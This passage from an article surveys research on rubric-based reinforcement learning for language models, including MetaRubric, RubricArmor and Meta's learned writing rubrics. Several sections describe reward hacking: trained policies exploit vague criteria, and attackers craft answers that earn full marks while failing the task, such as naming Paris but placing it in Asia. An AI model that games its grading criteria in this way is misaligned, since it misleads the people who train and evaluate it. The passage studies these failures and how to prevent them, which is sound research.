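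They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics from different versions of this process. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pool had 16 answers per prompt from several strong models. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often the rubric picked the same answer as GPT-4.1 from two strong ones.

| Rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Accuracy on strong pairs |
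|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers to determine the win rates. The researchers used the same model for both so that differences in preferences between the rubric writer and the evaluator would not confound the comparison. HealthBench is better evidence that the answers improved, because physicians wrote its criteria.

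The accuracy column is less convincing. Accuracy is below 50% because ties count as errors, so breaking ties at random would also raise it. On weaker answers, accuracy rose only from 66.2% with the first rubric to 69.8%.

The researchers also had a model sort the changes to the medical rubrics. Only 6.2% replaced vague language with specific requirements, and great pairs led to such changes only slightly more often than good pairs. More common changes included requiring explicit statements or justifications (16.7%). In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

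### A standard rubric that preferred the model's writing

None of these comparisons shows whether the judge would recognize expert work. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), which reports on a Meta research blog post from September 2026, describes a test of this with published writing. Meta's researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Judge models without a rubric preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task, the replacement scored higher than the original every time.

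Meta's explanation is that the rubrics tended to penalize deliberate omissions and reward breadth and fluent prose. For instance, a criterion that requires thorough coverage of earlier work gives no credit for skipping marginal papers so that readers can see the important ones.

The repair changes the instructions for writing rubrics:

1. The researchers collect passages by experts and have a model write alternatives for the same assignments.
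2. A model follows the instructions to write rubrics, and a judge scores both versions.
3. The researchers revise the instructions until the experts' passages score higher.
4. They train a writer on the resulting rubrics, then repeat the process with the improved writer to find new weaknesses.

No expert explains what is wrong with the model's version, so the standard comes entirely from the expert's text. The researchers ran a preliminary test on 52 sections from 13 papers and held out five of the papers for validation. Over seven revisions of the instructions, the score gap (human minus model) on the held-out papers went from −4.2 to +2.76. The revised instructions therefore favour the human text on new papers, but the test doesn't show why. A rubric could learn to recognize habits of human authors that have little to do with quality.

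Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on rubrics of this kind. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the model's paper sections scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics, and its stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Its Wikipedia articles improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta attributes the weak Wikipedia result partly to the weaker judge it used in training, and acknowledges that its rubrics may still be biased towards its own model.

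Only 38 human judgements support the results. The researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18. Readers of the stories preferred it 19 times out of 20. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, but the comparisons show only that training improved the model's writing, and none compares its text with an expert's. The claim of near-human quality therefore depends on the learned rubrics, and the claim that the first rubrics were wrong depends on the assumption that the published sections were better. Meta had not released its full technical report when Novaknown wrote about the work.

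### Rewording criteria from the policy's mistakes

Some vague wording goes unnoticed until a policy exploits it. In an example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. One answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, yet the judge credits it. A judge is less likely to make this mistake if the criterion says "asks for the patient's location" rather than "considers the patient's location".

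The researchers measured how much the judges' credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet the criterion, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Credit for answers without the required content can come from loose wording in the criterion or from a careless judge, and the test doesn't separate the two.

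MetaRubric deals with both. A criterion's score is the lowest of three ratings: whether the answer fulfils the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. At the end of each training stage, the method also moves weight towards the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. Then it revises the wording:

1. A model receives the prompt, the original rubric, the current rubric and one of the policy's answers, and rewrites one ambiguous criterion.
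2. The method scores held-out answers with the new wording and checks whether the verdicts agree better with a reference panel's.
3. A separate review checks that the new wording preserves the original requirement.

The new wording replaces the old only if it passes both checks. During training on HealthBench, the method revised 45.2% of 10,448 criteria at least once, and the average length rose from 40.8 to 46.3 words. So even the physicians' long criteria could often be made clearer.

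The table compares this with other ways of training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. MMOral-OPG tests questions about dental X-rays.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 13.28 | 25.72 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| Retraining on MetaRubric's final rubric only | 9.04 | 21.78 |

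MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO, but Dr. GRPO did about as well as MetaRubric without revising any criteria. Each result comes from one training run. Freezing both the criteria's wording and their weights lowered MetaRubric's score on HealthBench-Hard by 3.17 points, so the revisions seem to have helped within the method.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where a new policy trained with the final rubric did worse on both tests than GRPO with the fixed rubric. The researchers compare the new policy with the untrained model and conclude that the final rubric is not enough to reproduce the full method's gain. If better wording were the main benefit, the new policy should have learned more from the final rubric than from the original one. The researchers suggest that requirements emphasized late in training may suit the policy's later mistakes and be less useful at the start. The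 final weights may also have contributed, since they changed along with the wording.

### Attacking a rubric before training

If a criterion is fixed only after the policy exploits it, the policy has already learned something wrong. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding weaknesses before training. A model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw. A verifier confirms that the answer earns full marks, and a quality judge that does not see the criteria decides whether the flaw is real and serious. If it is, a repair step makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch it. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops after three in a row without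 an accepted revision.

In one of the paper's examples, the rubric checks only whether an answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. In another, the criterion mentions a definition of convergence but doesn't give one, so a wrong definition passes. For the reading-app rubric, the attacker might call a plan rigorous even though it gives the app to pupils whose parents volunteer. If the judge accepted it, the repair would have to specify how a rigorous plan assigns pupils.

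The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. Rubrics written in a single step ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The number of criteria per rubric hardly changed, rising from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so most of the gain came from better criteria.

They also trained three small policies on 2,000 chat prompts. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Its advantage was largest for the weakest policy, whose length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 15.6 to 24.3, compared with 22.8 for Zhang and colleagues' method. For the strongest policy, RubricArmor reached 42.4 and the next best method 42.2. The policies also improved on HealthBench-Hard, whose prompts differ greatly from the training prompts, by 2.0 to 3.3 points on average over five aspects of quality.

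The main weakness is that one model fills every role except the verifier. The quality judge runs separately from the attacker but has the same knowledge, so it will miss flaws the model can't recognize. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric.

### When sharper wording narrows the expert's meaning

Replacing "The plan is rigorous" with something specific means deciding what rigour requires, and the decision can exclude plans the expert would accept. This constructed test applies four wordings to four plans:

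| Criterion | Calls its methods rigorous, says nothing about groups | Draws lots for each pupil | Draws lots for whole classes | Compares two schools and explains the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is rigorous | May pass | Passes | Passes | Depends on the judge |
| States how the study assigns pupils to groups | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Assigns pupils to groups at random | Fails | Passes | Depends on the judge | Fails |
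| Assigns each pupil using a computer-generated list | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the second wording requires exactly what the expert asked for. The last is the most precise, and judges would probably apply it most consistently, but it rejects three plans that answer her complaint. She might object to comparing two schools, but her rubric's pitfall criterion already covers unsupported causal claims.

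ActReview's specific rubric has a similar problem. Its criterion about varying curvature or sharp edges would deny credit to a reviewer who proposed measuring the method's accuracy on real scans, which might be an equally good remedy. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a rebuttal shows only one plausible way to fix a weakness. Annotators checked 500 of the rewritten comments and found that 93.2% kept the reviewer's original concern, but this audit did not cover the rubrics. Some evidence suggests that the trained model did not simply learn the authors' solutions. In 50 cases where the rebuttal had only partly resolved the problem, the model went beyond the authors' answer or rejected it 66% of the time.

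Comparing two strong answers carries a different risk, because the difference between them may not matter. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the judgment that urgent imaging is essential for the patient may well be correct, but it came from GPT-4.1 rather than a doctor. The higher HealthBench scores suggest that such criteria were useful on average, although a rubric could still exclude good answers to particular prompts.

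The clearest sign that sharper criteria can do harm comes from an ablation of RubricArmor. On one set of difficult chat pairs, accuracy was 74.7% with the unrepaired rubric and 78.7% with the full method. It fell to 69.1% when the attacker only described possible flaws and did not write an answer containing them. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed flaws can penalize valid answers. Their prompts also tell the model not to exclude correct alternatives, but an instruction is weaker protection than an actual answer that the new wording must still accept.

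None of these studies appears to have asked the experts who wrote the original criteria or comments to check the new wording. MetaRubric's revised HealthBench criteria would be a good place to start checking. A physician could mark answers as acceptable or not on one point, and a judge could then grade them with the old and new wording. The share of acceptable answers that pass the old wording but fail the new one would measure how much the revision narrowed the physician's meaning, and the share of unacceptable answers that only the new wording rejects would measure how much it helped the judge catch bad answers.
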